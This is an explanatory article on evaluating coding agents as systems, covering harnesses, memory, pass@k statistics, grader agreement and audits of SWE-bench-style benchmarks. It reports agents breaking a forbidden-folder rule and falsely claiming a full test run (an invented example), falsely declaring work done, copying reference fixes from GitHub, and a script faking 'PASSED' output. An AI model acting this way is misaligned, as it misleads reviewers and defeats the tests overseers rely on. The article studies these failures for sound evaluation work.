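# How to evaluate coding agents as systems with memory, tools, policies and review outputs

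## What a coding agent is made of and what an evaluation can observe

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it work on a programming project. The model continues text, using patterns it learned in training. The software reads files, runs commands and returns the results to the model, so a person can ask for a change in ordinary words and receive edited code. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples.

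Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder that also holds the history of every change. An agent usually submits its work as a diff, which lists the lines it added and removed, or as a pull request, which combines a diff with a description so that other people can review the change before accepting it. Programmers check code with tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare what it does with what it should do.

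Tests are also the usual way to score a language model's programming. In the monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (August 2026), Jarmak objects that people evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. In deployment, the result also depends on what the surrounding software lets the agent see, remember and act on, and on what the agent's account of its work leads a reviewer to believe. Much of this does not show up in a test score.

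### Bare code generation

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a clear example of the older kind of test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes its 164 small, hand-written Python problems. Each problem gave the model the opening line of a function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do. In one problem, the function had to return a list with every number increased by one. The model wrote the rest of the function, and the test harness stopped it when it began something new, such as a second function. The harness then ran the problem's unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, and counted the answer as correct if it passed them all. The tested model, Codex (OpenAI later reused the name for its agent), solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3, the general model it was based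 on, solved none.

Chen and colleagues ran the code instead of comparing it with a reference solution because many different programs can do the same job. When they scored answers by textual overlap with the reference, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. They wrote the problems themselves because the model had been trained on public code from GitHub, which already included solutions to many existing exercises.

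In this design the model only writes code. It cannot open a second file, run its code or find out that a test failed. It is given no rules to follow, and nobody reads an account of its work. The score therefore mostly reflects the model, but it also depends on the randomness setting for the model's output. For one mid-sized version, the best setting was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. Later benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from real bug reports, use whole repositories but still score solutions by running tests.

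### The agent loop

An agent reaches its answer over many steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these steps for OpenAI's agent. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness (some papers say scaffold), first assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, the restrictions on running commands, the user's standing instructions, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request.

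The model either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, such as running a particular command in a particular folder. The request itself changes nothing. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, divides the step between three layers of software: the model chooses the action, the harness checks it against policy and passes it on, and the operating system or an outside service carries it out. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists four checks that a harness can make before anything runs: whether the tool is known, whether the arguments are valid, whether the action needs the user's approval, and whether the file path lies inside the project.

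If the tool call goes through, the harness adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. In UT Austin's example, the command runs a test suite, and the model reads the line "2 failed, 14 passed" before it chooses its next action. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message instead of a tool call.

Testing an agent therefore means testing a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. A fixed pairing of the two is a bundle. A score belongs to the bundle because the same model can do better or worse under a different harness. (An "evaluation harness" is separate software that hands out the test tasks and grades the results.) The trajectory is the ordered record of a run, including the request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which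 is the state of the world after the run. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

A trajectory is also incomplete. In the Codex requests that Bolin reproduces, the model's reasoning appears as a short readable summary and an encrypted block. An outside evaluator can therefore see what the agent did and what it received in return, but only a summary of its reasoning.

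### Tools, context and memory

An agent's tools determine what it can find out and what it can change. Codex has tools for running shell commands on the user's machine, keeping a plan and searching the web, and users can connect more. A shell gives an agent very broad access, enough to run the project's tests or delete the project.

A model can only take into account what fits in its context window, the maximum amount of text for a single call. When a long run fills the window, the harness has to shorten the model's input by clipping long outputs or replacing older events with a summary. Codex does this automatically past a certain length, and part of the replacement is again an encrypted item. So if an agent doesn't follow an instruction from the start of a long session, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether the model ignored the instruction or no longer had it in full.

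Memory is information from earlier work that the harness supplies in a later task. Each Claude Code session starts with an empty context, and Anthropic describes two ways to carry knowledge between sessions: CLAUDE.md files, in which the user writes instructions, and notes that the agent writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. Either can go out of date, and according to UT Austin's slides, stale instructions mislead every later session. Memory also means that two runs of the same bundle on the same task may not be the same test, because one may start with notes that the other lacks. The record of each run should therefore include the state of the memory at the start.

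### Enforced limits and written rules

A project owner who wants an agent to stay out of a folder can enforce a limit or write a rule. An enforced limit is a restriction in the computing environment that makes any attempt to write there fail. A written rule is a sentence in the request or in a project file, and the agent can break it. Anthropic explains in the Claude Code documentation that the program itself enforces its permission rules, while instructions in a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. Jarmak similarly points out that a safety warning in the prompt does not remove any of the agent's capabilities.

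Limits can also be enforced in different places. A harness can refuse a particular tool call, such as any command that begins with the instruction to delete files. But a command that the harness allows may start other programs that write files. Anthropic therefore also uses operating system restrictions, which every program started by a Claude Code command inherits. According to Bolin, Codex's own restrictions apply to its shell tool but not to tools that the user has connected from outside, which must supply their own safeguards. UT Austin separates what an agent can access from when it must stop and ask a person for approval.

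Enforced limits and written rules need different evidence. An evaluator can test an enforced limit directly. Jarmak recommends attempting the forbidden write with the agent's own credentials to check that it is refused, then confirming that the permitted action still works. Whether a written rule holds depends on what the agent does in each run, so the evaluator has to observe repeated runs. An unchanged folder behind an enforced limit doesn't show that the agent would have followed a written rule. In tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the software that the agents call enforces some of the policy, and the rest exists only as text in the agents' instructions.

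### A worked illustration

The following case is invented. A small web application has a bug: anyone who leaves the password field empty can log in. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug, to leave the migrations folder alone, to run the full test suite and to open a pull request. (Migrations are scripts that alter the structure of a database step by step. Editing an old one can leave two copies of the database with different structures, so many teams forbid it.)

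The agent searches the code, finds the login function and adds a check for an empty password. It also changes one line in a file in the migrations folder so that the database no longer accepts empty passwords either. It runs the three tests in the login test file, and they pass. It then opens a pull request with the description "Fixed the empty-password bug. Ran the full test suite; all tests pass."

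The evaluator runs hidden tests, which the agent has not seen, to decide whether its change counts as correct. The final code passes these tests, which check that the login refuses an empty password and that the rest of the application still works. The run therefore counts as a success in the resolve rate, the share of runs whose final code passes the hidden tests, even though the agent broke a rule and reported a check that it never made.

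| Question | Where the evaluator looks | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the login refuse an empty password? | Hidden tests, on the final code | Yes |
| Did the agent leave the migrations folder alone? | The diff, and the trajectory for edits that it later undid | No, it changed one line |
| Did it run the full test suite? | The tool calls in the trajectory | No, it ran one test file |
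| Is the pull request description true? | The description beside the trajectory | Not in its claim about the suite |
| Had the model received the rule? | The prompt that the harness assembled | Yes, in the request |

The false claim is the harder fault to catch because the diff contains no evidence about it. If the evaluator later runs the full suite and every test passes, the part of the sentence that says all tests pass turns out to be true, though the agent had no way of knowing it. A report is faithful only if the trajectory supports every claim in it, so the sentence is unfaithful regardless of later test results.

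Diffs, pull request descriptions, work reports and review comments are all review artefacts, which an agent produces so that others can judge work. A reviewer with little time may read nothing else. Bolin notes that every turn of Codex ends with a message to the user, even when the real product is the edited code. Such a message can be wrong without any intention to mislead. Jarmak retells one developer's account of an agent that resumed an interrupted job. It found a nearly finished task list and a folder with no pending edits, ticked off the remaining items and declared the work complete, although neither it nor the earlier attempt had changed anything. This is an anecdote, but the agent plausibly wrote its report from the text in its context, which was wrong about the repository. Jarmak recommends inspecting the diff, rerunning the tests and giving the agent's confidence no weight.

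The last row of the table matters when the rule comes from somewhere other than the request. Suppose the developer had stated the rule a week earlier, and the harness had failed to carry it into the new session. The diff would look the same, but the fault would lie with the memory, and a better model would not have fixed it.

### One run is not enough

Language models vary from run to run, so an agent that edits the migrations folder today may leave it alone tomorrow. Jarmak gives an example from CodeProbe, her own testing tool. One configuration led another by an average of 0.054 points across five tasks, but that entire lead came from one task, on which the other configuration scored unusually low and trailed by 0.300. After three runs per configuration, the overall lead had shrunk to 0.0035, and the lead on that task was zero.

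Two measures summarise an agent's repeated runs on the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with tau-bench, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time and its runs are independent, three runs all fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so pass@3 is 97.3%. All three succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so pass^3 is 34.3%.

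In practice nobody knows the true rate and an evaluator must estimate it. Making k runs and noting whether any succeeded gives a very noisy answer. Chen and colleagues instead made a larger number of runs, n, counted the successes, c, and asked how often a random choice of k runs out of the n would include a success. With C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimate for one task is

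pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

because C(n−c, k) counts the choices that consist of failures only. The matching estimate for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With 10 runs and 7 successes there are 120 ways to choose three runs. One of them contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, which gives 99.2% for pass@3 and 29.2% for pass^3. It is tempting to put 7/10 into the simpler calculation above, but Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased. Over many repetitions it comes out too low for pass@k, and by the same arithmetic too high for pass^k.

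The evaluator computes these figures for each task and then averages them, because the average success rate alone is not enough to calculate them. Anthropic mentions that an agent may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Its mean success rate is 70%, but its average pass^3 is 42.7%, compared with 34.3% for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task. Its average pass@3 is 93.7%. The runs also may not be independent, for example when several share a faulty service.

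The right measure depends on who deals with the failures. Pass@k suits a developer who asks for several attempts and keeps the best, provided that something can identify the best. Chen and colleagues found that a further-trained version of their model produced a correct answer within 100 attempts on 77.5% of the problems, as judged by the tests. When they picked a single answer without the tests, using the model's confidence in its own text, the figure was 44.5%. Pass^k suits an agent that works unattended, such as one that repairs failing builds overnight, because somebody has to deal with each failure. Pass^k can be much lower than the success rate on a single attempt. In 2024 GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on fewer than half of the tau-bench tasks, and in the retail part it succeeded eight times out of eight on fewer than a quarter.

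Neither formula defines success, so an evaluator can count a run as a success only if it passes the hidden tests, follows the written rules and ends with a faithful report. Under that definition, the login run would count as a failure, and c would fall by one.

### When people or models do the grading

Hidden tests can show whether the login works, but not whether a pull request description is clear or a review comment points to a real problem. Evaluators use human graders or a second language model to judge these, and they need to know whether two graders would agree.

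The plain share of matching verdicts can flatter the graders. Jarmak works through a case with 100 items. Each of two graders passes 90 items and fails 10, and their verdicts match on 90 of the 100. But graders who pass nearly everything will match often by luck. If each had handed out the same number of passes and fails at random, they would both pass an item 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance alone accounts for 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, measures how much of the remaining room the graders filled:

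kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 90% agreement here corresponds to a middling kappa. If two graders pass every item, they agree 100% of the time, but their kappa is undefined because the agreement expected by chance is also 100%. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, so kappas from different sets of items are hard to compare.

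A high kappa shows that graders agree with each other, but they can all be wrong. If two graders see only the pull request description from the login case, both will wrongly conclude that the agent ran the full test suite.

### How a weakness travels

Jarmak's larger argument is about mistakes like this, which start in one part of an evaluation and surface in another. She arranges the work around a coding agent as a chain in which each link relies on the one before it: measurement, grading, containment and recovery, the supply of context, human review, and finally the allocation of work and money. In the login case, if a team's tests don't cover the migrations rule, the team records a success. The grade is clean, so the change goes through with a light review. The agent's record improves, and the team gives it more work of the same sort with less supervision, even though everyone involved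 reasoned soundly from the information they had.

A later step in an evaluation cannot easily correct a flaw in an earlier one. More runs will not help if the tasks leave out the work that matters, and extra graders will not help if experts interpret the grading instructions differently. Adding a later check is usually easier than fixing the earlier instrument, but the team then uses that same instrument to judge the new check.

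One of Jarmak's experiments shows how hard it is to infer a coding agent's overall performance from that of one component, or the reverse. By three measures, a new search component was much better at finding the relevant parts of a repository for the agent, but the final score rose by only 0.0349 over 370 paired tasks. Her first estimate of the uncertainty around that increase was also too narrow, because she had treated the tasks as independent when they came from just 46 repositories.

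The chain is an argument that no experiment has tested as a whole. Jarmak drew on 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner accounts and graded the strength of the evidence herself, and no outside graders checked her labels. She rates 56% of the evidence items on measurement as strong, but only 10% of those on containment and recovery, where much of the case rests on reports of single incidents and on reasoning about how such systems fail. We hardly need an experiment to know that a bad measurement spoils what a team builds on it, but finding out how often this happens with coding agents, and at which link, would take empirical study.

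## Benchmarks graded by hidden tests, and audits of them

In Jarmak's chain, every later step relies on the measurement, and for most coding agents that measurement is a score on a benchmark with hidden tests. SWE-bench set the pattern. During 2026, several teams audited its tasks and those of its successors to see how often the tests grade an agent's work correctly.

### From a merged fix to a test task

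SWE-bench, released in 2023, builds its tasks from repairs that programmers have already made. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it was built. Each task starts from a resolved issue (a bug report or request on the code-hosting site GitHub) in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the pull request that resolved it. The builders separate the pull request into the fix, called the reference patch or gold patch, and the tests that came with it. They then restore the repository to its state just before the fix. The agent receives this snapshot and the issue text, but not the fix or the tests.

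After the run, the evaluation harness runs two groups of tests on the agent's version of the code. Tests in the first group fail on the snapshot and pass with the reference patch, so they should show whether the agent fixed the problem. Tests in the second group pass before and after the reference patch, so they should show whether the agent broke something else. The agent resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. In the invented login case, the empty-password test would belong to the first group and tests of ordinary logins to the second.

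This method produces realistic tasks with little effort. However, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that developers wrote most of the tests to confirm that one fix works, not to accept every working fix.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the worst tasks from SWE-bench. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro followed in 2025 with longer tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the public part of SWE-Bench Pro as 731 tasks from 11 repositories, in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. Each task has a human-written specification that lists the requirements and any new interfaces, and the reference patch often changes several files.

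Terminal-Bench has a different format. Each task consists of an English instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment with its own files and programs) and hidden tests, as Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Position*. The agent inspects files, runs commands, edits code or settings and recovers from its mistakes. When it stops, the tests examine the container's final state. They can check whether a program builds or a file has the right contents, and the task doesn't have to come from a pull request.

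If a benchmark runs its tests in the container where the agent worked, changes the agent made there can corrupt the grade. Dan and colleagues found this weakness in the original SWE-Bench Pro. A scripted agent that fixed nothing, but replaced the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED", received full marks. They now extract the agent's patch, apply it to a fresh container and run the tests there. This is harder to do when the answer consists of installed programs and settings rather than a patch.

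### A name that the issue never mentions

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked any fault an engineer reported. By this count, 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults serious enough that even a very capable programmer would fail them.

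The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that required a specific implementation detail. One such task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code that includes pyreverse, a program that draws class diagrams. According to the issue, pyreverse ignores type hints, which state what type a value should have. The issue includes a short class whose argument `a` is hinted as a string, and the requested diagram would show something like `a : String`.

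An agent could read the hint inside the existing drawing code, or write a helper function and call it anything. The project's developers wrote a helper called `get_annotation` and put it in the file `pylint/pyreverse/utils.py`. That name appears nowhere in the issue, but the hidden test file contains this line:

`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

If the agent's code has no function called `get_annotation` in that file, Python stops here with an import error and runs none of the tests in the test file, including any that would have confirmed the diagram is now right. The agent fails the task, as it would have if it had changed nothing.

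In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests covered functionality that the description left out. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues in one function, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 tasks, which OpenAI picked because o3 had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. The other 362 may contain similar faults that o3 overcame by guessing or recalling what the tests expected.

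OpenAI also found signs that models had memorized tasks. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that this parameter was introduced around version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so when given only the task's ID. This shows that the models had seen some of the answers in training, but not how much this raised their scores.

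The two problems make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the task description doesn't give, an agent that solves the problem from scratch fails, while one that remembers the project's later code passes.

### How many tasks are faulty, and what it does to scores

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents, which could run code in each repository, examined the flagged tasks several times before a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. OpenAI combined the two results to estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It did not review the other 445 tasks as deeply, so neither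 count includes faults that the filter missed.

Two other teams have since gone through the same 731 tasks.

| Reviewers | What they counted | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents and a researcher | Broken tasks of any kind | 200 | 27.4% |
| OpenAI: engineers | Broken tasks of any kind | 249 | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu: two language models | Tests that would reject a reasonable correct fix | 258 | 35% |
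| Dan and colleagues: models, then engineers | Tasks that they repaired or removed | 480 | 66% |

The last figure is much larger because it includes every repair to the grading files. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was a repair of this kind, such as running the tests for one package instead of the whole repository. Only 141 of the 480 tasks were counted because the tests required something the instructions did not state.

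Models can pass some broken tasks. When OpenAI did its audit, the best models already passed 80.3% of the public tasks, more than the 70% or so that would be possible if every broken task were impossible. Some faults even make a task easier, because OpenAI's categories include tests that check too little and so pass an incomplete fix. Subtracting the 30% estimate from a score therefore doesn't correct it.

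*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measures the effect of unstated requirements. It defines a specification-oracle gap as a case where passing the hidden tests (the "oracle" that decides whether an answer is right) requires information missing from the description, such as the name of a constant, the location of a module or the exact wording of a message. Ding's audit program reads the tests without running them and classifies every name, path and fixed value they depend on. On held-out examples, 89.2% of its reports were correct, and it found 92.9% of what it should have found.

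Ding ran the program on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which agents take a project through a series of dependent changes, called milestones. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports running each milestone three times to remove tests that pass or fail at random. But a test that needs a hidden name passes every time with the project's own code, so repeated runs cannot expose it.

Of the 98 graded milestones, 25 contain a test that depends on a name or path that the agent could neither read nor infer. In the 35 published runs Ding examined, build units (pieces of code that compile together) with such a dependency failed 80.6% of the time, against 48.4% for comparable units without one. This comparison alone does not prove that the hidden names caused the failures, because code with hidden names might also be harder for other reasons. To test the cause more directly, Ding took the reference solution, which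 passes, and withheld a single hidden name. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled.

Even so, removing the affected tests did not change the order of the leaderboard, though it did change scores within individual repositories. The affected tests favoured agents that reproduce the project's own names. In four other benchmarks, Ding found gaps in at least a third of the tasks where the descriptions were release notes or summaries written by a language model, but in almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them for their tests.

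Aggarwal and Hu flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) as too strict, meaning that their tests would reject some reasonable correct fixes, even though engineers had already screened the whole set. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged the task only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks with known answers, this procedure caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The 30 best public submissions resolved an average of 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others.

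Flagged tasks might just be hard, so Aggarwal and Hu tested the flags by running code. They had a language model loosen the test requirements that the task descriptions left open, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself. Of these, 61% passed. Loosening any test will let some wrong patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed, most of them on five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few patches from each of the five and found that those from four tasks had missed a related case that the original test covered.

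If all the newly passing patches on flagged tasks were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper bound, since a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser test doesn't check. One of the judges was also the model that loosened the tests, so the judging was not independent of the loosening.

This does not necessarily contradict Ding. The submissions would gain unequal amounts, which is enough to reorder those that are only a few tasks apart on a leaderboard. A large gap between two agents is much more likely to remain.

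Repairing the tasks gave the clearest evidence that they were at fault. Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that their automated audits had flagged. The engineers added the missing requirements to the instructions rather than changing the hidden tests to match. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then had to solve each new version from the text alone. One task, which no agent had ever passed, asked for a scanner of installed macOS applications. When the scanner could not read an application's name, agents followed the instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". After the engineers added that the ending should be removed, all five systems the team tried solved the task.

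### Answers that an agent can look up

The fixes behind these tasks are public, so an agent with internet access may be able to look them up instead of recalling them. Before the main experiment in *MemDev-Bench*, a benchmark for memory systems, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With open web access, the agent often retrieved the original pull request, and it resolved 93.3% of the tasks. When they told it in the prompt not to look for solutions and blocked search engines and public code-hosting sites, it resolved 73.2%.

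The difference of 20 points, or about 69 tasks, is larger than most gaps between competing models. Copying may not explain all of it, because blocking search engines also keeps an agent from ordinary documentation and discussions that a programmer would use. The experiment introduced the prompt and the block together, so it doesn't show how much the agent would have obeyed the written rule without the block.

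An agent that copies an answer may still be able to solve the task without copying. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The other 114 would also have counted toward its score if it had been graded only on the run with GitHub access.

Agents also differ in how often they look online. When Dan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 network access, only 32 of its 642 runs contacted a code-hosting site, and 25 of those downloaded the task's own repository. Two models could therefore get the same score while relying on retrieval to very different degrees. An evaluator can check the trajectories for retrieval or prevent it by blocking the network.

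Some benchmark containers included the answer, because the repository's change history contained changes made after the snapshot, among them the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from this history. Dan and colleagues removed the history and allowed the agent to contact only the model. Some agents that could not download a library then built a fake version of it outside their patch, so their runs passed in the agent's own container but failed in a clean one.

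Blocking network access does not remove what a model learned in training. The repositories and fixes in SWE-Bench Pro are older than the models that Dan and colleagues tested, so even results from their locked version cannot show whether a model worked out a fix or remembered it.

### Patches that pass and that maintainers would refuse

Hidden tests can also be too lenient. Dan and colleagues discarded a task that asked for a new cache because the tests covered only its error messages. A cache that never stored or found anything would have passed. *TestJack* (2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro task whose tests check only one of six required behaviours. The patch must add a database column for the locations of album images, but no graded test checks that it does. The repository contained tests that would have caught a missing column, but the benchmark had not selected them.

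Stricter tests can change leaderboard rankings as much as looser ones. Aggarwal and Hu cite an earlier project, SWE-ABS, which wrote extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. The extra tests rejected about 20% of the top 30 submissions' patches that had passed the original tests, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

Maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, decide whether to accept a change, even when it passes a thorough set of tests. In a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests by agents. The agents used five models released between 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For each pull request, the maintainers said whether they would accept it or ask for changes, and why. They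 did not know whether a person or an agent had written it.

Maintainers disagree with one another, and the same maintainer may judge a change differently on another day. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%, so METR treated that as the highest rate an agent could reasonably reach. If they would merge 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

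On this adjusted scale, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the hidden-test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after allowing for noise in their decisions, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem in the issue.

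The agents had one attempt each and could not revise their work after a comment, as human contributors usually can, so METR does not read the result as a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they would normally have, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The sample was also small, at three projects out of 12. The result shows that test scores overstated how ready these agents' first drafts were for merging, but the 24-point gap may not apply to agents from late 2026. METR's data do not settle whether the gap was growing. It appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year, but by only 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR looked just at the best model of each period.

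This study partly conflicts with the audits of strict tests. METR showed the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Aggarwal and Hu suspect a great many such rejections. The choice of patches probably explains part of the difference. Aggarwal and Hu used the 30 best submissions available, and these agents had 2,434 failures on the 117 flagged tasks but only 812 on the 296 tasks that neither judge flagged. Wrong code presumably caused a larger share of older agents' failures. As agents improve, unfair tests account for a growing share of the remaining failures. Maintainers also apply a higher standard than a loosened test does.

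### Proposals for better benchmarks

Gorinova and colleagues, all at the software company Tessl, argue that repairing individual tasks isn't enough. Like Jarmak, they object to scoring an agent as if it were only a model. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scores anywhere from 58.0% to 79.8% on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, depending on the harness. They want leaderboards to require the harness version, environment and dataset version with every entry, along with at least one comparison that changes something other than the model. This would take little work compared with building a new benchmark. They also want separate evidence about each part of the system, because a single score shows that something failed but not what to fix.

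Their other main complaint, that benchmarks judge every answer against one reference solution, fits the pylint task but is too broad as a description of SWE-bench. To check their judges, Aggarwal and Hu collected 157 Verified tasks that nearly all the top submissions had resolved with substantially different patches. The tests for those tasks clearly accept different solutions.

Gorinova and colleagues propose replacing tests based on one patch with behavioural tests that any correct solution would pass, and adding checks of design, such as whether the agent reused existing code. METR's result supports checking design, since maintainers rejected working patches for poor quality. But grading design requires human or model judges, and Gorinova and colleagues say the central open problem is how to specify what a system should do without prescribing how it does it.

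Some benchmark builders have started to write tasks from scratch. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems with tests that people wrote for it. Ding's comparison of benchmarks suggests that writing tasks from scratch should greatly reduce unstated requirements. But it costs more than collecting old pull requests, and the problems are unfamiliar to models only while they stay out of training data.

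*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard include an audit trail, which would work for existing benchmarks too. The trail would accompany the score and report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which hidden details the tests require, what they did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would give a second score for that part. Readers currently get much less information. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", a useful warning that gives no way to adjust a score. OpenAI published the results of its two audits but, as Ganhotra notes, not its verdicts on individual tasks, so other people cannot exclude the tasks it considers broken and recompute a score.

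*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of longer engineering tasks, gives a partial example of such a trail. Its builders reviewed all 2,912 runs on their leaderboard, 208 for each of 14 models. They set eight scores to zero, six because the agent had looked up a published design and two because it had broken the workspace rules. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 percentage points, and no rank changed. Readers could not have learned from the leaderboard alone that the cheating they found had so little effect on the ranking. The builders add that finding no attempts by a model does not prove there were none.

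Producing an audit trail takes work. Language models can do much of the searching, but their reports need checking. The engineers working with Dan and colleagues rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks. Audits also need repeating, because stronger agents expose faults that weaker ones never reached. Ganhotra wants the same standard for the private benchmarks that companies quote when they launch a model. That would be an improvement, but as long as the tasks stay secret, outsiders would have to trust the company about the audit as well as the score.

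### What a test score still shows

Results on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro give some idea of how informative a score is once most of these faults are gone. Dan and colleagues ran 11 systems on the 642 remaining tasks without network access and graded the results in a clean container. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code resolved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest system, which used Haiku 5.5, resolved 87.2%. Each task was solved by at least one system, so none is impossible.

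A resolved task on this version is good evidence that the agent found the relevant code in a real repository, produced the behaviour the tests check and kept the existing tests passing. Before the repairs, a failure could easily be due to a flaw in the benchmark, but now it is worth investigating, especially if every other system solves the task. Dan and colleagues suggest using the set as a routine check that a new version of an agent has not become worse.

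The scores can also distinguish systems whose performance differs clearly, but not those at the top. Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 99.1% of the tasks, a difference of two tasks from Opus 5 and well within the margin of error. Overall scores can also hide larger differences on hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are two percentage points apart on the full set, at 96.9% and 94.9%, and tie on 591 of the tasks. On the 51 hardest, Astra resolved 46 and Gemini 30. Dan and colleagues chose those 51 partly because several families of models had failed them, which lowers the scores on them. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would fail in ordinary work, but a gap of 16 tasks is hard to attribute to chance.

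## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

A gap between two leaderboard entries can come from the model, the harness or both. The Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6 are more than 20 points apart, but they may differ in more than the harness. To isolate the harness's effect, an experiment has to run the same model on the same tasks, with the same budget, under two harnesses.

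*Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) lists five things that can differ between two such conditions: the harness, the project's configuration of it (such as instruction files), the model, the tasks, and who answers if the agent asks a question. The harness is hard to keep constant because developers of popular harnesses release new versions every week, sometimes several a day.

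### Comparing results task by task

Some tasks are hard under any harness. If an evaluator averages each harness's results separately and treats the two averages as unrelated, the variation between easy and hard tasks counts as uncertainty twice. Subtracting the results task by task removes most of it. Jarmak gives the formula for n tasks:

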